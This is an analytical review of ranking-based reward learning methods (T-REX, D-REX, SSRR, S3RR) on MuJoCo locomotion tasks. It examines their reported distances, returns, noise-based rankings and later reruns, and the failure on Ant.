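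The reward network has three layers of 256 ReLU units. With HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, that makes about 136,000 adjustable weights, a lot to fit from nine runs. To reduce overfitting, Brown and colleagues trained five networks separately on different random pairs. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, so that networks with larger outputs wouldn't dominate, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, but all five learn from the same runs, so it can't remove errors that come from the demonstrations themselves.

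PPO then trained a new policy on the averaged reward plus the benchmark's own control cost. Brown and colleagues describe the control cost as a standard safety prior for robots, a built-in preference for small joint torques. It also supplies the one part of the true reward that cannot be computed directly by a network that takes only states as input. They report that a policy trained on the control cost alone does not move forward, as expected, because leaving the motors off minimizes that penalty. The forward motion must therefore come from the learned reward, although this check does not show how much the penalty helped once the body was moving.

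For each stage, they ran PPO five times and recorded five episodes from each resulting policy. All five runs seem to have used the same learned reward. If so, the published standard deviations reflect variation between PPO runs and between episodes, but not how much the results would change with retrained reward networks or new demonstrations.

### How far the policies travelled

The appendix to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2019) gives the results as distances, with ceilings of 199.11 metres for HalfCheetah, 15.94 metres for Hopper and 182.23 metres for Ant.

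| Task and stage | Best demonstration (m) | T-REX (m) | T-REX ÷ best demonstration | T-REX as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 3.7 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 1.4 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 1.6 | 72% |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 4.1 | 95% |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 1.9 | 63% |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 3.2 | 3% |
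| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 0.13 | 4% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight conditions. The ratios of its performance to the best demonstration's are highest in stage 1, partly because the best demonstrations in that stage were so poor. HalfCheetah's stage 1 policy went 3.7 times as far as its best demonstration, but only slightly further than the best run in stage 2. It closed less than a fifth of the gap to the ceiling, while the stage 3 policy closed about half of the gap with a much lower ratio.

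Hopper's results are closer to the ceiling but harder to interpret. The stage 2 demonstrations include every stage 1 run and three better ones, yet the policy trained on them covered only 10.10 metres, down from 15.13 in stage 1. Better demonstrations shouldn't hurt if the network is learning that speed is good. The drop may come from chance differences between learned rewards, which these standard deviations don't measure. GAIL, an imitation method that uses no ranking, also beat the best demonstration in every Hopper stage, so the Hopper gains are weaker evidence for learning from rankings than the HalfCheetah gains.

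Brown and colleagues also tested behavioural cloning from observation, which infers the demonstrator's likely actions from the sequence of states and then copies them. Trained on the best demonstration alone, it fell short of that demonstration in all eight conditions. In HalfCheetah's three stages, it covered 7.71, 23.59 and 57.13 metres. T-REX therefore exceeded the best demonstration where copying did not, at least in the two planar tasks. But in Ant's stage 2, the copied policy covered 26.56 metres, more than three times as far as T-REX's.

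In the abstract of the paper's first version, Brown and colleagues claimed performance "more than an order of magnitude" better than the best demonstration. They reduced this to "often more than twice" in the abstract published at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, where the claim covers Atari games as well as locomotion. In the final locomotion results, three of the eight conditions exceed a factor of two, a fourth falls just short of it, and none reaches five.

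### Ranking by return, scoring by distance

Brown and colleagues say in the main text that they evaluated performance under the true reward, which they also used for the ranking, but their appendix table gives results in metres. It is therefore worth checking whether the gains also hold when measured by return.

The benchmark's reward formulas allow a rough comparison of returns in HalfCheetah, where a metre is worth 20 points and the control cost is at most 600 points per episode if the motor commands stay within their limits. The stage 1 policy travelled 46.90 metres, worth 938 points, so its return is at least 338. The best demonstration travelled 12.52 metres, worth 250 points before any control cost, so the policy has the higher return. The policy also has the higher return in stage 3, with at least 2,268 points against at most 1,797 for the best demonstration. Only stage 2 is uncertain.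 The policy gained 332 points from its extra distance and could have lost them all by using the motors harder, though that seems unlikely because PPO training included a penalty for motor use.

In Hopper, each metre is worth 125 points, and the alive bonus adds at most 1,000 per episode. Even if the best demonstration stayed upright for the whole episode, the policy has the higher return in stage 1, however early it fell. Under the same assumption, the policy has the higher return in stage 3 if it stayed up for at least a fifth of a second, which it must have done to cover 15.80 metres. In stage 2, it needs to have stayed up for at least 3.3 seconds for this to hold. Covering 10.10 metres in less time would have required an average speed of over 3 metres per second, about one and a half times that of the ceiling policy.

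The choice of measure therefore doesn't undermine the HalfCheetah and Hopper results, but it matters a great deal in Ant, where standing still earns 1,000 points and the penalty for vigorous movement can far exceed the reward for distance covered.

### Faster in the same gait

Brown and colleagues also published images of the HalfCheetah gaits, which show what kind of movement T-REX rewarded. The PPO demonstrator first learned to crawl and later began trying to move upright. The stage 1 policy crawls in a similar style to the demonstrations, but faster. The stage 2 policy resembles a faster, partly stabilised version of its best demonstration. Brown and colleagues call the stage 3 gait near-optimal, although it covers 72% of the ceiling distance.

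At stage 1, the learner improved on the demonstrations by making their crawl nearly four times as fast. It did not work out from crawling that running would be better. This is what one would expect from a reward that rises with speed.

It is less clear why the policy kept crawling. The learned reward may have favoured the low posture of the better demonstrations as well as their speed. But the demonstrator, which was trained on the true reward, also crawled at first, so crawling may be the first decent gait PPO finds in this body. It would have been useful to start PPO from an upright running policy and train it on the stage 1 reward. If the policy had dropped into a crawl, the reward would have been the cause.

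### What the extrapolation plots show

A more direct test of the learned reward is to apply it to runs much better than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues did this for the stage 1 rewards in each task, plotting each trajectory's true return against the return predicted by the network. Demonstrations are in red, and other trajectories, some far better than any demonstration, are in blue. If the blue points continue the upward trend, the network has extrapolated correctly, in the sense that it gives more reward to better behaviour it never saw in training.

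Brown and colleagues report that T-REX outperforms its demonstrations when its predicted returns correlate strongly with the true returns, and that this correlation is weaker in Ant. The plots of predicted against true returns are the paper's best evidence that the learned reward extrapolates beyond the demonstrations, because they don't depend on how well PPO optimises that reward.

The plots rescale the predicted returns to match the scale of the true returns. Some rescaling is unavoidable because the ranking loss doesn't fix the size of the rewards, but it can make the predictions look more accurate than they are. Suppose three runs have true returns of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and one network predicts 1, 2 and 3 while another predicts 50, 100 and 150. After rescaling, both sets of predictions lie exactly on the diagonal. Agreement with the diagonal is therefore no evidence that the network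 can predict how much better one run is than another in absolute terms. Rescaling does preserve the order of the points and any bend in the trend, such as a levelling-off beyond the best demonstration.

Rescaling can also affect how much the learned reward counts against the control cost. Brown and colleagues divided the learned reward by its standard deviation before passing it to PPO, so its raw size doesn't determine that balance here. But the plots don't show whether the resulting trade-off between speed and effort resembled the true one.

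A second limitation is the choice of trajectories. The better runs in the plots probably come from later checkpoints of a learner trained on the true reward, so they show ordinary good running. PPO searches for whatever behaviour collects the most learned reward, even if no checkpoint produced it. In stage 1 on HalfCheetah, PPO ended up with a 47-metre crawl, although a run of nearly 200 metres should collect more learned reward if the reward ranks fast running correctly. Either PPO failed to find a better gait or the fast crawl collected more learned reward than the plots would suggest. Plotting the final policy's learned return on the same axes would have shown which explanation was right.

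A network that had learned only forward speed would also produce good plots in HalfCheetah. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a network has recovered the demonstrator's intention or just found a single input that rises with rank. This matters little in practice in HalfCheetah, because forward speed is nearly the whole objective.

### Rankings by time and rankings with errors

If speed is most of what the network needs to learn, the ranking shouldn't have to be exact. Brown and colleagues tested this by ranking the same demonstrations by when PPO had produced them instead of by return. This assumes that a learner improves with practice, so later runs are usually better. An observer could then train T-REX by recording someone's attempts in order.

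| Task and stage | Ranked by return (m) | Ranked by time (m) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

With time-ordered rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in the same seven conditions, and in four of the eight it travelled farther than with rankings by return. The time-ordered result for HalfCheetah stage 3 is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 57.43 metres against 3.84 for the ranking by return. In Hopper, the gain over the best demonstration was smaller with time order than with ranking by return, by about two fifths in stage 1 and three fifths in stage 3.

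Nobody had to judge the runs for this experiment, but it still depended on the true reward. Later runs were better because PPO had trained on that reward, and Brown and colleagues had used true return to decide which runs belonged to each stage. A person practising a skill may improve less steadily, or may get faster while picking up a bad habit that would count as progress if the runs were ranked by time.

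For Hopper's stage 1, they also deliberately added errors to the ranking. Starting from the correct order, they repeatedly swapped neighbouring trajectories and measured the share of all pairs still in the right order. They ran nine trials at each noise level. Performance declined gradually as the noise increased, and T-REX was relatively robust with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

With nine trajectories, 15% is about five of the 36 pairs. Five swaps of neighboring runs at different places in the list could produce that many errors while leaving every bad run far below every good one. The test is therefore a fair model of a ranker who confuses runs of similar quality, but a weak model of one with a consistent bias, such as a preference for high hops over fast ones, because those errors all push the learned reward in the same direction. The test did not measure how much a biased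 ranking would hurt, and Hopper's stage 1 was already one of T-REX's most successful conditions.

### The case for regularisation

Brown and colleagues suggest that a large network could extrapolate accurately from so few runs probably because ranked pairs have a "powerful regularizing effect", meaning that they keep a flexible model from fitting accidents of its training data. A single ranked pair rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would otherwise explain any set of demonstrations. With many pairs, the network has to find features that correlate with rank throughout the set, which should discourage it from memorising one trajectory.

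They add that a ranked set of bad and mediocre runs covers more states than expert runs, which visit only a narrow set, and teaches the network what to avoid as well as what to seek. This is an advantage over methods that copy every demonstration. T-REX also learns its reward without trial runs in the simulator, because fitting the ranking is an ordinary classification problem.

The argument plausibly explains why T-REX doesn't overfit within the demonstrated range, but it is less convincing beyond that range, where "faster is better" and "2 metres per second is best" can satisfy the same constraints. The locomotion results also don't improve with the number of constraints. The stage 1 sets for HalfCheetah and Hopper have 36 pairs of runs each and produced the two largest ratios, while Ant's stage 2 has 780 pairs, by far the most, and produced the only failure. The comparison isn't controlled,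 because the bodies differ and each network was trained on 5,000 snippet pairs regardless of the number of runs. Still, a simpler explanation fits HalfCheetah at least as well, namely that rank rose with speed and the network extrapolated the trend.

### Why Ant failed

A simple goal that the learner can observe is not enough for T-REX to succeed. T-REX does not succeed on Ant, even though the aim is again to go forward, the learner's inputs again include the x-velocity, and PPO covers 182 metres when it trains on the true reward.

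Brown and colleagues attribute the stage 2 failure to the weaker correlation between learned and true returns in Ant. But the plot of this correlation uses the stage 1 reward, and the policy trained on that reward traveled further than the best stage 1 demonstration. The plot also doesn't show why the network learned a worse reward for Ant.

One possible cause is the ranking itself. This is an inference from the reward formula, since Brown and colleagues don't report what separated the good Ant runs from the bad ones. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the same step length and control-cost weight for older versions of Ant and the current one, so a metre is worth 20 points there too.

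At that rate, the 1.56 metres covered by the best stage 1 demonstration are worth 31 points. An ant that runs all eight motors at 0.30 of full command loses 360 points to control cost over 1,000 steps, and at 0.32 it loses 410. That difference in effort is too small to notice on video, but it changes the score by 50 points, more than the best run gained by moving forward. Unless some of the other runs travelled a long way backwards, distance can't have had much influence on the order of these twelve runs.

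Survival would have mattered more than distance, but surviving longer could lower an ant's return. Uniformly random motor commands incur an average penalty of 1.33 points per step, more than the alive bonus of 1. An ant moving this way loses an average of a third of a point for every step it stays healthy, so one that flips over early can outrank one that keeps thrashing until the end. Staying healthy raises the return only if the commands are below about half of full command, assuming all the motors work equally hard. The early ranking would therefore mostly reward low effort.

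T-REX doesn't observe motor commands, so it would have to learn about effort from its visible effects, such as slow joints and a steady torso. A policy trained with PPO could then get a high learned reward by keeping nearly still, and the added control cost would also favour this. If its episodes ran to full length, the stage 1 policy averaged 0.1 metres per second, which is consistent with this explanation. Its apparent success, travelling 3.37 metres farther than the best demonstration, adds only 67 points, so a slightly higher control cost could have made its true return lower than that demonstration's.

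The hypothesis is harder to sustain for stage 2. The best demonstration there covered 54.64 metres, which earned it 1,093 points, so distance must have influenced the top of the ranking. How much it influenced the rest depends on how many of the forty ants walked. If ten walked and thirty stayed roughly in place, 435 of the 780 pairs would compare two ants that stayed roughly in place, and effort and survival would decide most of those. But another 300 pairs would compare a walker with a non-walker, and a network could get nearly all of them right from forward speed alone. Low effort at the bottom of the ranking therefore can't fully explain the result unless something also made forward speed hard to detect.

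A mixed ranking might have done so. If the worst ants thrash, the middling ones keep still and the best ones walk, then leg movement indicates a worse rank among the lower runs and a better rank among the higher ones. The network would need to distinguish movement that carries the body forward from movement that doesn't. It had six snippet comparisons per pair of runs to learn this from, and many more inputs than in the other tasks. Older Gym documentation lists 111 inputs for Ant, 84 of them contact forces. Brown and colleagues don't state which version of MuJoCo they used, so the contact inputs may have added more coincidental patterns, or they may have been stuck at zero because of the fault that users reported on GitHub in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*.

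Ant is also the only one of the three bodies that can move sideways. A reward for movement in general, rather than movement along the x-axis, could produce an ant that walks in circles or off to one side and ends with a small x-position. The time-ordered policy's 1.28 metres in stage 2 could mean that the ant hardly moved or that it walked in the wrong direction. The published gait images show only HalfCheetah.

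The stage 2 policy may not have failed by the measure that generated the ranking. Suppose the best demonstration stayed healthy throughout and used half of full command on every motor. Before any contact cost, it would earn 1,093 points for distance and 1,000 for health and lose 1,000 for control, for a return of 1,093. An ant that stayed healthy and covered 7.34 metres using a tenth of full command would earn 147 for distance and 1,000 for health and lose 40 for control, for a return of 1,107. These command levels are invented, but the example shows that a policy can travel much less far than a demonstration and still earn about the same return.

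If effort and survival did shape the ranking, Ant's goal wasn't simple. In that case, its true reward had competing parts over the demonstrated range, and T-REX failed to learn the one that mattered most at higher speeds, which would be early evidence that richer objectives are harder for the method. If the ranking mostly followed distance, the failure is more troubling, because a bigger body with more inputs would then be enough to make T-REX fail even when the goal is just to go forward. Re-ranking the same forty runs by distance and training again would help separate the two explanations, as would publishing the distance, survival time and control cost of each run.

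## Experiments that generate rankings by adding noise

T-REX must be given a ranking, which may have contributed to its problems in Ant. D-REX generates its own ranking by adding noise to a policy cloned from the demonstrator, so almost all the behaviour it ranks is no better than the demonstrator's.

### From 1,000 recorded steps to 100 ranked runs

For each MuJoCo task, Brown and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps from a partly trained PPO policy and used them to clone the policy. They then ran the clone, replacing its action at each step with a fixed probability ε. A replacement action sets every motor command to a random value between −1 and 1. With ε at 0.25, about 250 actions in a 1,000-step run are random.

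Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and recorded five runs at each. D-REX ranks these 100 runs by noise level, without anyone scoring or watching them. The least noisy runs rank highest, and runs from the same level are tied. The rest of the method is close to T-REX. They trained three reward networks, each on 5,000 pairs of snippets of up to 50 steps, to give a higher total reward to the snippet from the less noisy run. They then averaged the networks' outputs and ran PPO on the averaged reward for a million steps.

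They also discarded any pair whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which they found made reward learning more stable. This left 105 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. The labels become more reliable, but the learner compares clean runs only with runs in which at least 30% of the actions are random. It never directly compares a good run with a slightly worse one, although small differences between good runs seem the most useful guide to further improvement.

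### When noise makes behaviour worse

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random play and that performance keeps falling as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption by estimating how many mistakes the clone makes. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, then at noise level ε it picks a worse one with probability of about 1 − β(1 − ε). For β = 0.6 and a run of 1,000 steps, that gives about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1.

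Adding noise has to increase the number of mistakes, but it doesn't have to lower the return. The derivation treats all states alike and allows only one good action in each, whereas in practice some mistakes are harmless and others are disastrous. A random action may even help a demonstrator with a consistent fault. Experiments give better evidence that noise lowers the return. Brown and colleagues plotted the clone's return against the noise level in Hopper and HalfCheetah, and it fell almost without interruption to the level of random play.

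The assumption that noise lowers return suits locomotion because running takes coordinated torques over many steps, and random commands mostly work against each other. Noise makes a half-cheetah slow down and a hopper topple. The assumption is less certain for Ant, where the penalty for random commands is only a third of the penalty for full command on every motor. Noise could therefore raise the return of a demonstrator whose commands are large enough. Brown and colleagues did not test D-REX on Ant.

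The assumption can fail when the task has a target speed. Suppose the true reward is again the negative distance from 2 metres per second, the demonstrator runs at 3, and increasing noise slows it to 2 and then to 1. The true rewards are −1, 0 and −1, so the middle run is the best. D-REX would still rank the run at 3 first, and the learned reward would encourage the policy to go even faster. If the demonstrator ran at 1.5, the ranking would be correct but, as with T-REX, would not show that the reward falls above 2 metres per second.

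Rankings generated by noise also give little information about trade-offs between objectives. If a hopper should go both far and high, random actions reduce distance and height together, so no comparison shows how much height is worth giving up for an extra metre of distance. Brown and colleagues suggest that noise reveals the relative weights of features. Features more common in noisy runs probably lower the reward, those more common in clean runs probably raise it, and those equally common at every noise level probably don't matter. This is a reasonable way to guess whether a feature is good or bad, but a poor way to guess how much it matters, because how fast a feature deteriorates under noise depends on the body and the policy rather than on the true reward. Noise also makes movement jerky, so smoothness will look valuable even if it has no effect on the true reward.

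### D-REX's returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah

The table gives true returns.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,072.0 (1,574.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 (96.1) |

D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77% in Hopper and 418% in HalfCheetah. Brown and colleagues describe one 1,000-step recording per task, but Hopper's average and best demonstration returns differ, so those figures must cover more than one episode. The hopper may have fallen and restarted within the 1,000 steps.

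The percentage in HalfCheetah is large in large part because the demonstrator was very weak. The PPO ceiling in the T-REX experiments was 199 metres, or between 3,382 and 3,982 points depending on control cost. The demonstrator earned about 5% of that score, and D-REX earned between 24% and 29%. D-REX's policy must have covered between 49 and 79 metres, similar to or somewhat better than the 47 metres T-REX covered when trained on its poorest demonstrations.

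The clone's score of −115.9, with a standard deviation of 179.8, is more surprising. It was far below the demonstrator's score and not much better than that of random commands, which lose roughly 200 points to control cost. If the clone that generated the ranking was equally poor, the top and bottom of the ranking were only about a hundred points apart, and many individual runs must have been out of order. It would be hard to explain how a policy reached 973 points from such a ranking if the network had to recover a detailed objective. The result would make sense if the network needed only a weak signal that moving forward goes with less noise.

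D-REX's scores on Hopper varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 1,574.2 over 20 test runs. With that much variation, some runs must have scored below the best demonstration unless at least one scored more than about 4,600, well above Gymnasium's reward threshold of 3,800. The policy probably hopped well in some episodes and fell early in others. GAIL, which uses no ranking, scored higher than D-REX on this task.

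Both results are the best of three PPO runs with different random seeds. Brown and colleagues chose the best run by true return, which a user without access to the true reward couldn't do. For normally distributed results, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation across seeds were 500 points, selection alone would add more than 400 points, nearly half of D-REX's 904-point lead in Hopper. In HalfCheetah, the lead is large relative to the spread between test runs, but the paper does not report the spread between seeds.

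### SSRR and the shape of the decline

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this distorts the learned reward. They consider three runs with rising noise and fix the predicted returns of the cleanest and the noisiest. The ranking loss is then lowest when the middle run's predicted return is halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%.

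The theorem is correct, but the example exaggerates a real weakness. The theorem assumes that each run's predicted return can be set freely. A real network assigns rewards to states, and a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a clean one, so their predicted returns should be close. D-REX's MuJoCo experiments would also have discarded the comparison between 0% and 1% noise.

This spacing error is fairly harmless when the objective is to maximise one quantity, but potentially serious when the objective involves a trade-off. Suppose noise reduces a runner's speed from 1.0 to 0.3 and then to 0.1 metres per second, and the learned reward puts the middle run halfway between the others. A gain of 0.2 metres per second at the bottom then adds as much reward as a gain of 0.7 at the top. The learned reward rises more gently at higher speeds, but it never falls, so if only speed matters,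 the fastest policy is still the best. If speed has to be weighed against effort, the gentler slope could make the policy stop accelerating too soon.

Chen and colleagues replace the even spacing with a fitted curve. In five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, they injected noise into trained policies and found that return followed an S-shaped curve,

return at noise ε = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

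where c sets the height of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ its position and y₀ the vertical offset. The average R² was 0.996, against 0.812 for the relationship that they attribute to D-REX. The Atari fits are weak evidence, since a curve with four adjustable parameters can hardly miss five noise levels. The MuJoCo fits use 20 levels and are more convincing. However, the policies in these tests had trained to convergence on the true reward, and a mediocre demonstrator's performance may decline differently.

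Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) can't measure true returns, so it uses a reward learned by Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL) instead. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a reward network to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to the AIRL policy, scores the noisy runs with the AIRL reward and fits the S-curve to those scores. It then trains a new reward network, which takes both states and actions as input, so that each run's total reward matches its value on the curve. Reinforcement learning on this second reward produces the final policy.

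The AIRL reward is unreliable for clumsy behaviour because its network trains only on the demonstrations and on a policy that imitates them. Noisy-AIRL, a variant by Chen and colleagues, randomises up to a quarter of the policy's actions during training and reweights the samples to compensate. The reward network then learns from a wider range of behaviour before it scores the noisy runs.

The S-curve corrects the spacing between noise levels but keeps D-REX's assumption that more noise always makes performance worse. It has no turning point, so it could not represent a runner that improves with a little noise and gets worse with more. The curve also doesn't extend past the demonstrator, because noise can't go below zero. SSRR may give the final network a better-proportioned reward to extrapolate from, but the extrapolation still depends on the network.

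### Better rewards, or better noisy runs?

Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, giving both methods the same noisy runs. A behavioural clone produced the runs in one condition, as in the original D-REX, and Noisy-AIRL produced them in another. The table gives the average correlation between learned and true returns over five data sets.

| Task | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, cloned runs |
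|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

In HalfCheetah, every combination of method and noisy runs works fairly well. In Hopper, the source of the noisy runs matters much more than the method, since both methods fail with runs from a clone and succeed with runs from Noisy-AIRL. The fitted curve makes a large difference only in Ant, and only with Noisy-AIRL runs. The paper's introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797 in Hopper rather than −0.023. The higher figure matches D-REX with runs from ordinary AIRL, and it seems to be the basis for the abstract's claim that earlier work achieves about 0.75.

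These correlations cover both the noisy training runs and unseen runs from a reinforcement learner at different stages of training. A reward can correlate highly partly by separating clean from random behaviour, so the 0.94 correlation doesn't measure how well it orders the runs that are better than the demonstrations.

The policies provide a more direct test. SSRR's policies earned 2,853 in HalfCheetah, 3,298 in Hopper and 3,944 in Ant, which is 2.6 to 3.3 times the best demonstration. D-REX's policies also beat the best demonstration in every task, earning 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on the one of five learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward, so the true reward again influenced the choice of result.

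Chen and colleagues also turned off the rule that ends an episode after a fall in Hopper and Ant, because with the rule on, a reward of 1 for every step would correlate almost perfectly with the true return. This change makes their D-REX scores hard to compare with the original ones, but it strengthens the evidence from Ant. Even with a full alive bonus, a return of 2,185 requires at least 59 metres of forward progress, and 3,944 requires at least 147. T-REX's failure on Ant therefore doesn't mean that ranked behaviour can never teach an ant to walk. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify what helped. For example, Chen and colleagues used soft actor-critic rather than PPO for reinforcement learning.

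### Making the learner worse instead of its actions

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raised two objections to random noise. First, its effect depends on timing, since a random action does little harm while a robot is idle. Second, it produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. A half-cheetah given random commands stays more or less in place, but noise is unlikely to make it run backwards, which earns far less reward.

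Their alternative, S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions and uses the severity of the conditions as the degradation level. One version reduces the number of demonstrations from ten to one. Another shrinks the networks from five layers to one. A third increases a penalty on the policy network's weights, which pushes many of those weights towards zero. The rest of the procedure follows SSRR.

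| | Fewer demonstrations | Smaller networks | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, correlation | 0.936 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| HalfCheetah, return (best demonstration 1,246) | 573 | 4,968 | 8,022 |
| Ant, correlation | 0.941 | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Ant, return (best demonstration 1,559) | 956 | 944 | 952 |

The 8,022 points in HalfCheetah are more than six times the best demonstration and about twice the PPO ceiling from the T-REX experiments. The task allows about twice that score, since a fully trained soft actor-critic policy scored 15,948 in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Chen and colleagues describe the result as 415% better than SSRR, but their SSRR scores are the same as in the 2020 paper, where the best demonstration was weaker.

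All three versions fell below the best demonstration in Ant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower reward correlation may be the cause, but the version with fewer demonstrations had a correlation of 0.941 there, the same as SSRR's in HalfCheetah. That version also failed in HalfCheetah, with a correlation of 0.936. A high correlation on recorded runs evidently doesn't ensure a good policy. This looks like reward misidentification, although a failure of the reinforcement learner could produce the same scores.

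The Ant returns are within 12 points of one another and just below the 1,000 that a motionless ant earns. All three policies may have learned to stand nearly still, perhaps because the reward favoured stability or low effort over progress. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't report how far the ants moved.

Systematic degradation also did not always produce steadily worse behaviour. With the weight penalty, the policy performed well at settings of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading behaviour suits every task. This is a practical problem for the whole approach, because a user without the true reward would struggle to tell which method had produced a sensible ranking.

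### Reruns with other demonstrators

A later comparison was much less favourable to T-REX. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) used T-REX as a baseline for their own method on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a two-legged body that also moves in a plane. They collected 100 demonstrations per task from a suboptimal PPO policy and sorted them into four quality levels for T-REX. They left out D-REX because D-REX changes only the source of the ranking.

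They also tested a version of T-REX whose reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. For HalfCheetah, these were three measures that fall as forward speed rises, plus control cost, so the learner started with the quantities that mattered. The table compares both versions with the D-REX reruns from the SSRR paper. All figures are true returns.

| Rerun | Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Policy | Beats the best? |
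|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX, by Chen and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | Yes |
| D-REX, by Chen and colleagues | Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | Yes |
| D-REX, by Chen and colleagues | Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | Yes |
| T-REX, by Shah and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | No |
| T-REX, by Shah and colleagues | Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | No |
| T-REX, by Shah and colleagues | Walker2d | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | No |
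| T-REX with chosen features, by Shah and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,535 | Yes |
| T-REX with chosen features, by Shah and colleagues | Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 2,657 | No |
| T-REX with chosen features, by Shah and colleagues | Walker2d | 968 | 4,293 | 90 | No |

Standard T-REX beat the average demonstration in HalfCheetah and Hopper but never the best one. In Hopper and Walker2d, the best of the 100 runs was already very good, which left little room for improvement, and no version of Shah and colleagues' own method beat the best run in either environment. T-REX still did very badly in Walker2d, where its return of 20 was close to that of the worst demonstration.

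HalfCheetah is the more informative case because the best demonstration was far below the highest achievable return. Its return of 1,483 is within the possible range for the best demonstration in stage 3 of the original T-REX experiments, where T-REX earned at least 2,268. In the rerun, T-REX earned only 1,017. The demonstrations could explain the gap, since the original ones came from successive checkpoints of an improving learner and had a complete ranking, whereas these came from one suboptimal policy and were ranked in four levels. Shah and colleagues also did little tuning, which could have contributed. However, T-REX did exceptionally well in HalfCheetah in a separate test, in which they removed the best 10% to 40% of the demonstrations.

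With hand-picked features, T-REX earned a higher return in all three tasks and narrowly beat the best half-cheetah demonstration. This suggests that T-REX had struggled partly because it had to find the relevant quantities among the raw observations, even in a task where forward speed is one of the inputs. It also suggests that T-REX would do worse on an objective whose relevant quantities are harder to find.

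Shah and colleagues also checked whether each policy was at least as good as the demonstrations on all the chosen features at once. In Hopper, these include forward speed, height, torso angle and control cost. They divided the policy's success rate by the rate at which one random demonstration matched or beat another. T-REX scored 0.00 in all three locomotion tasks, even in Hopper, where its average return was well above that of the demonstrations. They attribute such scores to a learner that heavily optimizes one or a few features and neglects the others. The true return can still be high if the neglected features carry little weight, but such a policy would fail an objective that required every feature to stay acceptable.

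### Mistakes that are not random

Adding noise is a convenient way to generate bad behaviour, but people's mistakes usually have more structure. A novice may consistently use a slow gait without any random twitching. *Imitating the Imperfect* reflects this difference by taking its suboptimal demonstrations from an early checkpoint of a soft actor-critic learner, on the grounds that even a mistaken expert acts better than at random. The early half-cheetah checkpoint scored 4,030, more than any demonstration in the D-REX or SSRR experiments on that task.

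With such a policy, the differences D-REX finds between clean and noisy runs may not be the differences between good and mediocre ones. A reward trained on noise could learn to penalise twitching and falls, and might then score a smooth but slow gait above a faster, rougher one. In HalfCheetah, speed also falls as noise increases, so the reward could still guide the policy in the right direction. The risk is greater if noise hardly affects the quality that distinguishes an expert.

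The experiments in *Imitating the Imperfect* bear on this only indirectly. They simulate six demonstrators of unequal skill by mixing samples from the early checkpoint with samples from the fully trained policy. One baseline, ILEED, models poor behaviour as uniformly random action. With skill levels spread widely, it scored 1,526 in HalfCheetah, against 8,751 for the paper's own method. The random-mistake assumption may explain little of ILEED's low score, because behavioural cloning and GAIL, which don't model mistakes as random, also did badly (2,318 and 3,036), and ILEED cannot improve through practice in the simulator. The paper does not compare its method with T-REX, D-REX or SSRR, and its demonstrations already include the best behaviour available. Its method still scored little more than half the 15,948 of the policy that supplied the good samples.

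## Control experiments: how much of the gain comes from the test environment

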